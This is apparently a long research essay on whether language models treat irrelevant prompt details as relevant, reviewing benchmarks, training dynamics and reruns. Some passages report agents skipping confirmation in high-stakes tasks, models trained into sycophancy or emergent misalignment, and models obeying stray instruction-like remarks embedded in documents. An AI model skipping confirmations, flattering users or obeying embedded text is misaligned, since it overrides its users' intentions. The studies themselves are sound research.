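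We would also expect this if the models were simply following instructions. The standard prompt for written responses told the model that "you need to refer to the user's persona to answer questions", so a model that mentions the tableware is doing what the prompt asked. The reminder prompt added that some preferences could be ignored, but this changed the models' success at ignoring them by at most 8 points, sometimes for the worse. This is weak evidence that obedience isn't the full explanation, because the reminder still addressed the model as a personalised assistant that should refer to the user's persona.

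Feng, Gan and colleagues favour a different explanation. They gave a model a request for a cat's Valentine's Day gift, along with the irrelevant fact that the cat's owner enjoyed lively reunions. Adding that fact made words such as "reunion" and "lively" far more probable in the response. If models simply tend to repeat words from their prompt, the habit could begin in pretraining, without any influence from raters.

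### When the prompt asks for personalisation

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026) shows more clearly what the prompt contributes. Each of its ten fictional users has a memory of about 152 items, five of which are preferences about the assistant's role, format, tone, use of emoji and the like, or what to call the user. The model writes messages on the user's behalf for 39 formal tasks, such as resolving a tax discrepancy. Three annotators had to agree on whether each preference suited each task. A second model checked which preferences appeared in the message.

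All ten models tested applied many preferences that they should have left out. One model opened a letter to an insurance agent with "It's Rambo here!" because the user liked that nickname. The prompt, which followed a template from OpenAI, included the instruction that the memories "should be considered" when constructing a response. The researchers then added an instruction to include only appropriate preferences and suppress the others, and retested four of the models.

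| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | With the added instruction | Suitable preferences applied | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro's error rate fell by more than 70 points, and the model still applied most of the suitable preferences. So it could distinguish suitable preferences from unsuitable ones, but did not act on the distinction until the prompt instructed it to. Much of the over-use in this test seems to come from how models read prompts by default, rather than from an inability to recognise irrelevance. Training may still be responsible, since it presumably sets that default. The remaining errors, especially DeepSeek's, need another explanation.

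BenchPreS also differs from the notebook problem in that last year's price is a fact, whereas "prefers a humorous tone" is close to a standing instruction. Models that have learned to obey every instruction would fail this test even if they were good at ignoring irrelevant facts. Yoon and colleagues found some support for this explanation. In two model families, turning on explicit reasoning improved scores on a separate test of instruction following, but it also made the models apply more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable.

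Yoon and colleagues suggest that current training rewards models for following preferences and seldom teaches them when not to apply one. This is close to the data-composition hypothesis, but they tested only finished assistants and did not vary the training. In a real product, another possible cause is the software that selects memories for the prompt. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that such systems retrieve memories even when they are completely irrelevant, and that models then give them too much weight. A model might reasonably treat those memories as if somebody had picked them for the request.

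More recent models have related problems. *The Memory Trap* (Lampinen, 2026) compared sessions with and without memory in six models, including Claude Fable and GPT-5.6. After users had asked agents to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, the resulting memories led the agents to skip it in simulated high-stakes tasks too. This was partly because agents sometimes recorded a narrow request as a general rule. Following an overly broad note is a different mistake from treating an irrelevant fact as relevant.

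Models also fail to use facts they do need. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences. It first asked about each preference directly, then set a separate task where the preference should matter. A model might recall a pollen allergy and still plan a spring outing that ignored it. The best system acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on only 16.3% with the whole conversation history in its prompt, but 54.6% when a memory program first condensed that history into short facts.

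These results show that models don't assume relevance so strongly that they use everything they are given. They may still make a weaker assumption, mainly about short statements placed beside a request, as in RPEval and in most exercises. But any detail is also harder to find in a long history, so the gain from condensing it is only weak evidence that models treat short facts differently.

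## How training on such prompts could produce the assumption

A shortage of unneeded facts allows a model to assume that every fact matters, but doesn't explain why it would. One way to look for a cause is to compare two rules that a model could learn from word problems: use every number in the problem, or use only what the question needs.

The notebook problem has the same answer under both rules if last year's price is left out. Supervised training lowers the model's loss, which is $-\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the training response. Two models that give this response the same probability have the same loss, even if they follow different rules. The rules can lead to different losses only on a problem with an unneeded number, such as last year's price.

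This is a general problem in machine learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes how the same training process can produce many models that score equally well on familiar data but behave differently on other data, depending on arbitrary choices made during training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails on other data. "Use every number" fits that definition if the test problems contain as few irrelevant numbers as the training problems.

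### An example with 10,000 problems

Suppose a model trains on 10,000 problems with four quantities each, and 6% of the problems, close to Wu's count for GSM8K, contain one quantity that the answer does not need. The two rules would then differ on only 600 problems. Of the 40,000 quantities in the problems, the answers would depend on 39,400, or 98.5%.

A reader who knew only these totals would start with odds of about 66 to 1 that the answer needs any given quantity. Bayes' rule says how far a clue should shift those odds:

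$$\frac{P(\text{unneeded} \mid \text{clue})}{P(\text{needed} \mid \text{clue})} = \frac{600}{39{,}400} \times \frac{P(\text{clue} \mid \text{unneeded})}{P(\text{clue} \mid \text{needed})}$$

For the reader to think there is a 50% chance that a quantity is unneeded, a clue must be about 66 times more likely to appear with an unneeded quantity than with a needed one. Suppose the words "last year" are only 20 times more likely to. The chance that the quantity is unneeded is then 23%, so the reader should still use it.

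The same totals suggest why a model might learn the cruder rule. Using every number selects the right quantities in 94% of the problems. Selecting only the quantities the question needs would do better if the model never misclassified one. But if it misclassifies each quantity with probability $e$, it gets all four right with probability $(1-e)^4$, which falls below 94% once $e$ exceeds about 1.5%. A model with a higher error rate than that scores better by using every number. Clean data could therefore cause the habit, not merely allow it, while a model is still bad at judging relevance.

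The table repeats the calculation with unneeded quantities in 30% of the problems, roughly the share in AddSub.

| | 6% of problems | 30% of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that separate the two rules | 600 | 3,000 |
| Quantities that the answer needs | 98.5% | 92.5% |
| Strength of clue required for even odds | 66 | 12 |
| Chance that a "last year" quantity is unneeded | 23% | 62% |
| Highest possible score from using every number | 94% | 70% |
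| Error rate above which selecting scores worse | 1.5% | 8.5% |

With the larger share, the reader should leave last year's price out, and even a rather unreliable model does better by selecting which facts to use. So the composition of the data can matter a good deal, but only when the clues to a fact's relevance are weak. If the question is how many ducks a farm has, a competent reader is practically certain that the hens are irrelevant. Evidence that strong would easily outweigh odds of either 12 to 1 or 66 to 1. The data should matter more for facts whose relevance is hard to judge, such as a new soap mentioned in a description of a rash.

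Worked solutions could also teach the habit more directly than final answers do. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes an open mathematical model that was instruction-tuned on 776,000 problems with written-out solutions. When a problem contains no irrelevant numbers, its solution eventually uses every number in the prompt. A model trained to predict the next token could therefore learn to expect that any unused number will appear later in the solution. Solutions that explicitly identify a number as irrelevant would teach the opposite.

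### Solvers that learned the regularities of exercises

Programs that solve word problems have exploited such regularities before. The oldest ones followed rules written by experts instead of learning from examples. One such rule was a template in which one person has some objects and gives a few to another. *Why are NLP Models Fumbling at Elementary Math?*, a survey by Sundaram, Gurajada and colleagues (2022), reports that these programs handled irrelevant information well because the rules directed them to the parts that mattered. They handled unfamiliar wording badly, and researchers moved to solvers that learned from collections of problems.

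The learned solvers relied heavily on patterns in those collections. The best one that Patel and colleagues tested scored 88.7% on the complete MAWPS problems and still scored 77.7% when they deleted the questions. Always choosing the most common form of equation scored 17.7%. The solver did make some use of the questions. With the questions restored, it solved 71.0% of the problems that it could not solve without them.

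They also built a solver that received the words of a problem but not their order. It scored 77.9% on MAWPS, and on the other collection they tested, it usually based its answer on a single word. When a problem said that 3 letters were delivered at "every" house and that there were 8 houses, the solver correctly multiplied. When the problem instead gave 24 letters in all and asked for the number of houses, it multiplied again and answered 72.

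That mistake is about which operation to use, since both numbers matter in both versions. SVAMP gives more direct evidence about relevance. The best solver scored 43.8% on the full set and 50.7% when the researchers left out the 281 problems with added irrelevant information. These figures imply a score of about 26% on those 281 problems. Some of them also had other edits, so the irrelevant information may not account for the whole gap.

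Sundaram and colleagues blame both the data, in which the same wordings and equations keep recurring, and the design of the solvers. These solvers were small programs trained on a few thousand problems, with little other information to use. They show that a program can learn the conventions of exercises and rely on them, but a language model has already been trained on much of the web before it sees its first exercise.

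### Which problems still teach in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works differently, because a problem stops affecting the model once the model has mastered it. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a common method called group relative policy optimization, which researchers still use as a standard baseline, for example in *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026). The advantage of attempt $i$ compares its reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group of attempts at the same problem:

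$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of attempts and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Training makes an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The table applies the formula to three invented groups of 16 attempts, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

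| Problem | What the attempts do | Advantage of using every number | Advantage of leaving one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, not yet mastered | 12 use every number and succeed; 4 overlook one and fail | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| One unneeded number | 12 use every number and fail; 4 leave out the right one and succeed | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Clean, mastered | all 16 use every number and succeed | 0 | – |

At first, clean problems push the model toward using every number, because overlooking one leads to a wrong answer. Once every attempt succeeds, each reward equals the group's mean, so the push disappears. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) mentions that a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model, if the developer uses one, still has an effect. Problems with unneeded numbers continue to train the model as long as it sometimes gets them wrong.

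*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes the same process with an equation from evolutionary biology. If $T_t$ is the share of attempts that use every number at step $t$, then

$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \text{Cov}(\omega_t, s)$$

where $s$ is 1 for an attempt that uses every number and 0 for any other, and $\omega_t$ is the factor by which the training step multiplies that attempt's probability.

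*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) checks the equation exactly in a small simulation. The equation implies that a habit can spread without earning any reward itself, as long as it is more common among successful attempts than failed ones. If the attempts that use every number also happen to be the ones with careful arithmetic, training will favor both habits.

Many developers speed up training by discarding the groups that provide no training signal. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and academic partners, drops every problem that the model gets right on all 16 attempts or wrong on all 16. The number of problems solved on every attempt kept rising during its training. In the example of 10,000 problems, suppose the model has mastered 90% of the clean ones but none of the 600 with an unneeded quantity, and gets mixed results on everything it has not mastered.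 Dropping the mastered problems leaves 940 clean ones and all 600 with an unneeded quantity, which now make up 39% of the total instead of 6%. This kind of training should therefore weaken the habit, even if unneeded facts are fairly rare at the start.

Reinforcement learning can fail to correct the habit if it is too strong. A model that always uses the extra number fails on every attempt, so all the rewards are again equal and it learns nothing. If it leaves the number out in 5% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success is 56% with 16 attempts and 96% with the 64 that *DeepSeekMath* used. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes *DAPO*'s method because it tends to discard the hardest problems along with the easiest, and proposes spending more attempts on the hard ones. A training set with no unneeded facts can't correct the habit, however many attempts the model makes.

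### Would a capable model learn the wrong rule?

The argument so far assumes that using every number is the easier rule to learn. That is plausible for a solver that can barely interpret the question, because four numbers allow 15 different selections of one or more, and the rule reduces these to one. But a model that can interpret the notebook problem well enough to multiply the price by the number of notebooks can probably already leave out last year's price, so the better rule of using only the relevant numbers may take no extra learning.

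An artificial task suggests that language models have no general preference for using every detail they are given. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 200 examples in which the answer was always 2 more than the first number and 2 less than the second. A model could learn to add 2 to the first number, subtract 2 from the second, or average the two. All three rules fit every example equally well, but only averaging uses both numbers. For the test pair 17 and 5, the rules give 19, 3 and 11. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, added 2 to the first number in 65.3% of tests and subtracted 2 from the second in the other 34.7%, so it never took the average. It may simply have preferred a shorter calculation, which in this task meant ignoring one of the numbers.

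The same researchers also trained the model on invented clinical cases, some of which suggested a diagnosis early on. The suggestion added no medical evidence but was right 70% of the time. On new cases, a misleading suggestion reduced accuracy from 65.8% to 37.0%. The suggestion had been a useful guide to the diagnosis in training, whereas clean exercises give the model no particular reason to rely on an irrelevant fact. A misleading suggestion might also have swayed the model before this training.

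In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how many exceptions a model needs before it drops a bad rule. They trained RoBERTa, an earlier kind of language model, to classify sentences that fitted both a grammatical rule, such as whether the main verb ended in "-ing", and a superficial one, such as whether "the" came before "a". They then replaced up to 1% of the sentences with exceptions that fitted only the grammatical rule. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to the grammatical rule when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the sentences were exceptions. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on a million never fully switched. The standard version of RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, sometimes favoured the grammatical rule even with no exceptions, and in one task it needed only 0.1%.

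By that standard, 600 problems in 10,000 would be more than enough, and current models have been trained on far more than 30 billion words. This is a serious difficulty for the data-composition hypothesis, because unneeded facts could be rare in training and still common enough to teach a model trained on that much text to ignore them.

Other results are less reassuring. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) found that how many exceptions a model needs depends on how easily it can detect the feature it should be using. They trained a small network on sequences of numbers. When the right feature was as easy to detect as the misleading one, exceptions making up 0.1% of the data were enough to eliminate the errors. When the right feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, the network kept failing even when exceptions were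 a large part of the data. They also cite work by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen on the language model BERT, which had learned to treat one sentence as following from another whenever the two shared the same words, even though about 10% of the training examples with shared words contradicted that rule.

Rare exceptions can also delay learning without preventing it. In a simulation in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021), the learner tended to get stuck at the misleading rule's accuracy, and it stayed there longer when exceptions were rarer. In the example of 10,000 problems, the model would stay at 94% accuracy for a long time, and a short training run might end before the model improved.

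Together, these experiments support a limited version of the hypothesis. A capable model should learn from a few examples to ignore the hens, because they are easy to recognize as irrelevant. It might need many more examples to learn which details of a rash to ignore. Most of the experiments used tasks much simpler than conversation, and none involved a modern assistant, so the exact percentages don't apply to one.

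The effect of clean exercises also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. If a base model already selects facts well, clean exercises will do little to change that, since selecting well produces the right answers. If it already tends to use everything, perhaps because it has read so many textbook exercises, clean training will leave that tendency in place. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Echo Chamber* that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviors that models learned in pretraining. Simulations in a forum post, *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, similarly suggest that when two ways of doing a task earn the same reward, training can strengthen whichever one the model started with. Clean assistant training might therefore preserve or exaggerate the habit without having created it.

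### A habit for exercises or for every prompt

A model could also learn to assume that every number matters in exercises, but not in other prompts. It would then be following a convention of mathematics lessons, like the schoolchildren who calculated the captain's age. In the example above, the convention holds for 98.5% of quantities, but a model that can recognize an exercise need not apply it to an email.

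If the habit is limited to prompts that look like exercises, models should make these errors often in short, self-contained problems and rarely when the same facts appear in a letter or a report. Making a prompt look less like an exercise should reduce the errors. Adding unneeded facts to mathematics training should improve performance in mathematics and change little elsewhere. If the habit is broad, the models most easily misled by last year's price should also be the ones that mention the nursing job to the landlord and make too much of a stray email. Training on mathematics problems with unneeded facts should then help with all three.

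Research on other habits shows that either outcome is possible. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medical or legal advice, and measured the same behavior in others. The two rates were closely related:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

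$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for each pair of domains. Sycophancy transferred almost one for one, so a model that flattered users in half of its legal answers also flattered them in about half of its finance answers. Unsafe advice usually transferred less. If the relevance assumption behaves like sycophancy, a habit learned from mathematics could appear in almost any domain. But every training response in these experiments displayed the behavior, whereas a correct response to a clean exercise doesn't display the assumption.

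The setting in which a model learns a habit also affects how far the habit spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models under different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Some learned to mention goblins in every answer, and others learned to agree with users' wrong solutions. The closer a prompt kept the model to its default character as an assistant, the more the habit spread to other prompts, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models they used. An experiment supported a causal link. The researchers first trained a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, then taught it sycophancy under that prompt. The gap between its sycophancy under the playful prompt and under other prompts shrank from 26.0 to 5.6 points.

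Assistants are probably trained on most exercises in their default character, which would favor a habit that extends to other tasks. However, Zhao, Wu and colleagues varied the standing instructions, not the kind of task, and an exercise differs from an email task mainly in what the user writes. A model could keep the same character for both and still treat them differently.

Evidence of broad transfer also needs careful controls. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models trained on narrow sets of bad examples became misaligned more generally, but that the effect was very sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, but differences in response length explained most of the reversal. Length could also confound an experiment that adds unneeded facts to exercises, because the additions make the prompts longer. The experiment would need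 a comparison set of equally long prompts in which every fact matters.

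## Whether current models use facts they should ignore

A model can fail the notebook problem in two ways. In over-use, it treats an unneeded fact as part of the calculation, so it may subtract 1 dollar from the price and answer 18. In disturbance, the extra sentence makes an ordinary slip more likely, so the model may leave last year's price out of the calculation but multiply 6 by 4 and get 26. Only over-use is evidence of the relevance assumption, but both produce a wrong answer, so accuracy scores don't separate them.

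A model's written reasoning often shows which failure occurred. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) examined the reasoning of models answering questions about images that contained irrelevant cues. Wrong answers mentioned the cue much more often than right ones. Models with extra training in reasoning also generally mentioned it more than the models they came from. A mention doesn't prove over-use, since a model may bring up a cue to dismiss it, but a dismissed cue should seldom lead to a wrong answer.

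Test designers can also make over-use unlikely. The mathematics prompts in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) contain several complete problems and an instruction to ignore every question except the one repeated at the end. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) adds rules that are logically unrelated to the chain of reasoning the model has to follow. If a model does worse under these conditions, the cause is probably disturbance rather than over-use.

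### The kiwi problem

The best-known evidence of over-use comes from a team mostly at Apple. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. For a set they called GSM-NoOp, they added a statement that looks relevant but changes nothing. (A "no-op" is a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.)

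In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both answered 185, and their working shows that they subtracted the five smaller kiwis.

Accuracy fell for every model tested. GPT-4o went from 94.9% to 63.0%, and the small model Phi-3-mini dropped by more than 65%.

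Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the problems in the models' training data "included only necessary information for solving questions", which is nearly the data-composition hypothesis. They also suggested that training data may have contained similar phrases that did call for subtraction. Models often multiplied when they saw the word "discount", for instance, whatever the context. This second explanation is different, because a model that had learned to link a phrase with an operation could make the kiwi error even if it had seen plenty of unneeded facts, provided those facts used other phrases. Both suggestions were conjectures, and "only" is too strong for GSM8K, where Wu found an unneeded condition in about 6% of problems.

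Another of their experiments is harder to explain as a misreading of the question. They put eight solved GSM-NoOp problems in the prompt, all with solutions that ignored the added statement. Llama 3 8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. If these models had only been unsure whether small kiwis count, the eight examples should have helped.

### The 2026 rerun

In March 2026, researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 problems, using the three published examples as a guide. They dropped the problems with malformed clauses, which left 945. Accuracy on these problems fell by almost exactly as much as in the original study.

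GPT-5.5 then labeled each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant, and judged only 117 of the 945 (12.4%) truly irrelevant. On those 117, the three models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The clauses that passed included a discount for buying at least 50 anchors, in a problem where the discount did not apply, and a worker's days off in a month before the one in question. One that failed was a remark that three of a basketball player's shots "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". That remark plausibly changes the player's score, so a model that adjusted the total was arguably right.

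The rerun used the GPT-4o snapshot that was current when the original study came out. The same model that had lost 32 points in 2024 lost almost nothing on the audited clauses, so progress between 2024 and 2026 can't explain the difference. The choice of clauses can explain it, which suggests that much of the original drop may also have come from ambiguous problems.

But the audit probably removed some fair tests too. One rejected clause said that an item had been on sale for €12 last month, and another said that the same bags held 8 kilograms last season. Both closely resemble last year's price in the notebook problem, which most readers would leave out of the calculation. By GPT-5.5's standard, the notebook problem might well have counted as ambiguous.

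The audit may also be circular. If GPT-5.5 has the relevance assumption itself, it will tend to call a clause ambiguous whenever a language model would be likely to use it. The remaining clauses would then be the ones that models already ignore, and the drop would be close to zero whether or not models are good at judging relevance. A second audit by Claude Opus kept 36% of the clauses, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. That is reassuring, since it leaves about 340 problems, but the second auditor was also a language model, from the same family as the one that wrote the clauses. The two auditors often disagreed, with an agreement score (κ) of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human judges would have been a better check.

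The audited set is also small, at 117 problems. For a model that gets about 95% of problems right, that gives a margin of error of roughly 4 points either way, so a drop of two or three points could go undetected, but not one of 32 points.

### A reasonable reading that is still an assumption

The researchers who reran the test concluded that the models were making a sensible judgement, because a speaker would have no reason to mention that some of the fruit is small unless it mattered. On this view, 185 is a defensible answer to the kiwi problem, since the speaker may want Oliver to leave out the small ones. If the question has two defensible answers, a model that answers 185 isn't necessarily reasoning badly.

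The rerun bears more on whether models should assume that the details in a prompt are relevant than on whether they do, so it does not weaken the case that they make this assumption. A model that uses a fact on the grounds that it must be there for a reason is assuming relevance, whether or not it is right to. People do the same when they follow Grice's maxim of relation.

In the audited problems, models seem to stop assuming that every detail matters when the wording makes a fact's irrelevance plain, as with a discount that requires a larger order. This fits the calculation in the previous section, where the scarcity of unneeded facts in training matters only if the clues to relevance are weak. It also fits the possibility that models learned the assumption from ordinary human conversation in pretraining, so we can't tell from the rerun what caused it.

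A sharper test would vary the source of the remark about small kiwis, placing it either in the question itself or in an automatic caption pasted in by accident. If models are reasoning about why a speaker mentioned the kiwis, they should use the remark less often when it comes from the caption. If models use it equally often in both cases, they are probably responding to the presence of the fact and not to anyone's reasons for supplying it.

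### The same number in a harmless sentence

Qu and Gomes (2026) separate over-use from disturbance most directly, in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. They made their own version of GSM-NoOp and paired each misleading clause with two harmless ones, one that used the same number in a description irrelevant to the calculation and one that contained no digits. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with each addition for three models that worked step by step.

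| Model | Harmless clause without digits | Harmless clause with the same number | Misleading clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 |

Extra text on its own did almost no harm, and an extra number did a little. Between 70% and 87% of the total loss appeared only when the clause seemed relevant to the problem. So these models failed mainly through over-use and less through disturbance. Llama's written solutions support this. It failed about 1,100 of the 5,000 problems with misleading clauses, and in 720 of those failures it used the number from the clause.

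The results were different when the models had to answer without writing out any steps. Llama's accuracy was only 24.1% on the plain problems, and the misleading clause lowered it by 10.1 points. The harmless clause with the same number lowered it by 6.7 points, so most of the loss seems to come from the disturbance of adding a clause rather than from its misleading content.

Qu and Gomes also traced where in the network the error arises. Llama processes a prompt through 80 layers. For a problem the model had got wrong, they replaced its internal representation, one layer at a time, with its representation of the harmless version, and measured how far this restored the probability of the right answer. Replacement at any layer up to the 22nd restored it fully. By the 36th, replacement had only about a tenth of the effect, so the error had already occurred. Other experiments suggested that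 the model selects which operations to perform between layers 22 and 36, and attaches particular numbers to them around the 40th. The mention of small kiwis apparently leads the model to plan a subtraction before it identifies what to subtract.

This is good evidence that the models treated the clauses as relevant, but not that doing so was a mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the misleading clauses, and the researchers picked ones plausible enough to distract. Many of those clauses might have failed the rerun's audit. All three models also date from 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones.

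### Documents, chats and look-alikes

Most broader benchmarks mix the two failures. *GSM-Noise* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that open models were easier to throw off than closed ones, but its problems imitate the messy way real users write, which includes more than irrelevant facts. Asking the models to tidy up each problem before solving it improved their results by 2% to 12%.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested different kinds of extra material separately. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, takes questions from 11 existing datasets and adds a random document, a random chat between a user and ChatGPT, or misleading text that a model wrote to resemble the question. The table shows some scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025.

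| Test | Clean | Random document | Random chat | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Graduate-level science | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Questions that need several documents | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Social bias | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| Retail customer service with tools | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Average of all 11 datasets | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |

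The averages are harmonic means, which give low scores extra weight. Ordinary averages would be 80.2, 74.2, 67.3 and 57.0. The study's most striking figure is a fall of 80.6% for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The fall is that large mainly because the model's score on one tool-use test dropped to 0.8, which pulled down its harmonic mean. Its ordinary average fell from 48.5 to 26.8, or about 45%.

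The drop with random documents mostly measures disturbance, since a passage on an unrelated subject offers little for a model to use. Look-alike documents could lower scores either by disturbing the model or by being over-used. In competition mathematics they did no more harm than random text, so there is no sign of over-use there. On questions that need several documents, they lowered scores by 51 points. But that task requires finding evidence in the supplied text, and a reader who knows that most of the documents are useless can still be misled by a convincing one, so the drop doesn't show that models assume everything matters.

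Lee and colleagues argue that even random text can make models misaligned, and cite Gemini's drop from 94.0% to 60.5% on the social bias test. But their table lists the 60.5% under look-alikes. With a random document, Gemini scored 90.0%, which is much weaker evidence for the claim.

Lee and colleagues also found that the more closely added text of any kind resembled the question, the longer models reasoned and the worse they did. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, so the amount of text doesn't explain the effect. They conclude that the models mistook similar text for useful information, although a model that carefully checked a plausible fact and rejected it would also reason for longer. In another experiment, Qwen3-4B-Thinking was given simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant statistics added. When it answered wrongly, its attention (the weight the network gives to each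 part of the prompt) fell much more heavily on the statistics. This suggests over-use, but attention can't show whether the model was using the statistics or having trouble ignoring them.

Giving models document search and a calculator raised their scores on the clean questions but lowered them on the noisy ones, compared with models without tools. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop partly to agents relying on whatever their tools return, which would be a form of over-use that matters for real work. They also built a training set, NoisyInstruct, to reduce these losses.

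### Answers that flip while the average holds

Pure disturbance is easiest to measure with text that nobody could take for a fact. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of random made-up words before ordinary test questions. They collected 20 answers to each question without the words and 20 with them, and calculated the change in accuracy on each question, $\Delta_i$. Their measure of instability ignores the direction of the change:

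$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 50% to 100% on one question and falls from 100% to 50% on another. Its average accuracy stays the same, but its instability is 50%. The researchers also measured the average drop in accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Since 20 answers vary somewhat by chance, they estimated how large both measures would be if the words had no effect, and subtracted those estimates. The table shows some of their results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

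| Model | Accuracy without added words | Average change | Instability | Loss on worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.5's average score changed by at most 0.9 points on each of the four tests in the study, though some of its individual answers changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average fell 5.9 points on a test of factual recall, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rose 8.5 points on a test of graduate-level science.

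The pattern doesn't look like over-use. Made-up words can't suggest a subtraction, and they improved some answers and worsened others. The affected questions also differed from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. In the rerun of GSM-NoOp, by contrast, the content of the added clause predicted the errors. With made-up words, Zhang and colleagues found no link between a question's ambiguity and the change in accuracy, though questions on which a model was already unsure tended to change more.

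The table may overstate the problem for everyday use, because the models answered with little or no reasoning. When GPT-4.1 worked step by step, its loss on the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro questions fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. GPT-5.4 also improved sharply with a little reasoning, though more reasoning did not remove the effect entirely.

Irrelevant text can disturb base models too, so assistant training can't be the only cause. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, studied five base models. In one example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the model's score for "Berlin" by 1.1. This cuts the odds of "Berlin" against any word whose score stays the same to about a third of what they were. The added sentence mainly weakens the support that the question gives to the right answer, as some of the network's attention shifts to the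 added words. An unneeded fact can also help: adding "The capital of France is Paris" instead raises the score for "Berlin" by 1.8, presumably because it shows what kind of answer to give.

### Stray remarks that models obey

Models also over-use text that looks like an instruction. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, built a benchmark called DistractionIF around tasks such as translating a document or extracting names from it. Each document contains three stray remarks, such as an editor's note to revise a paragraph or a leftover "Output as JSON" label. The model should treat these remarks as part of the text, and it passes only if it completes the task in the right format without following any of them.

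In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, larger models did worse. Without explicit reasoning, the pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion). The strict scoring magnifies the gap. If both models always did the task correctly and resisted each remark independently, these pass rates would mean that the smallest resisted a single remark 87% of the time and the largest 72%. Reasoning made the small and medium-sized models worse, but improved the three models, including the largest, that use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network is active for each token.

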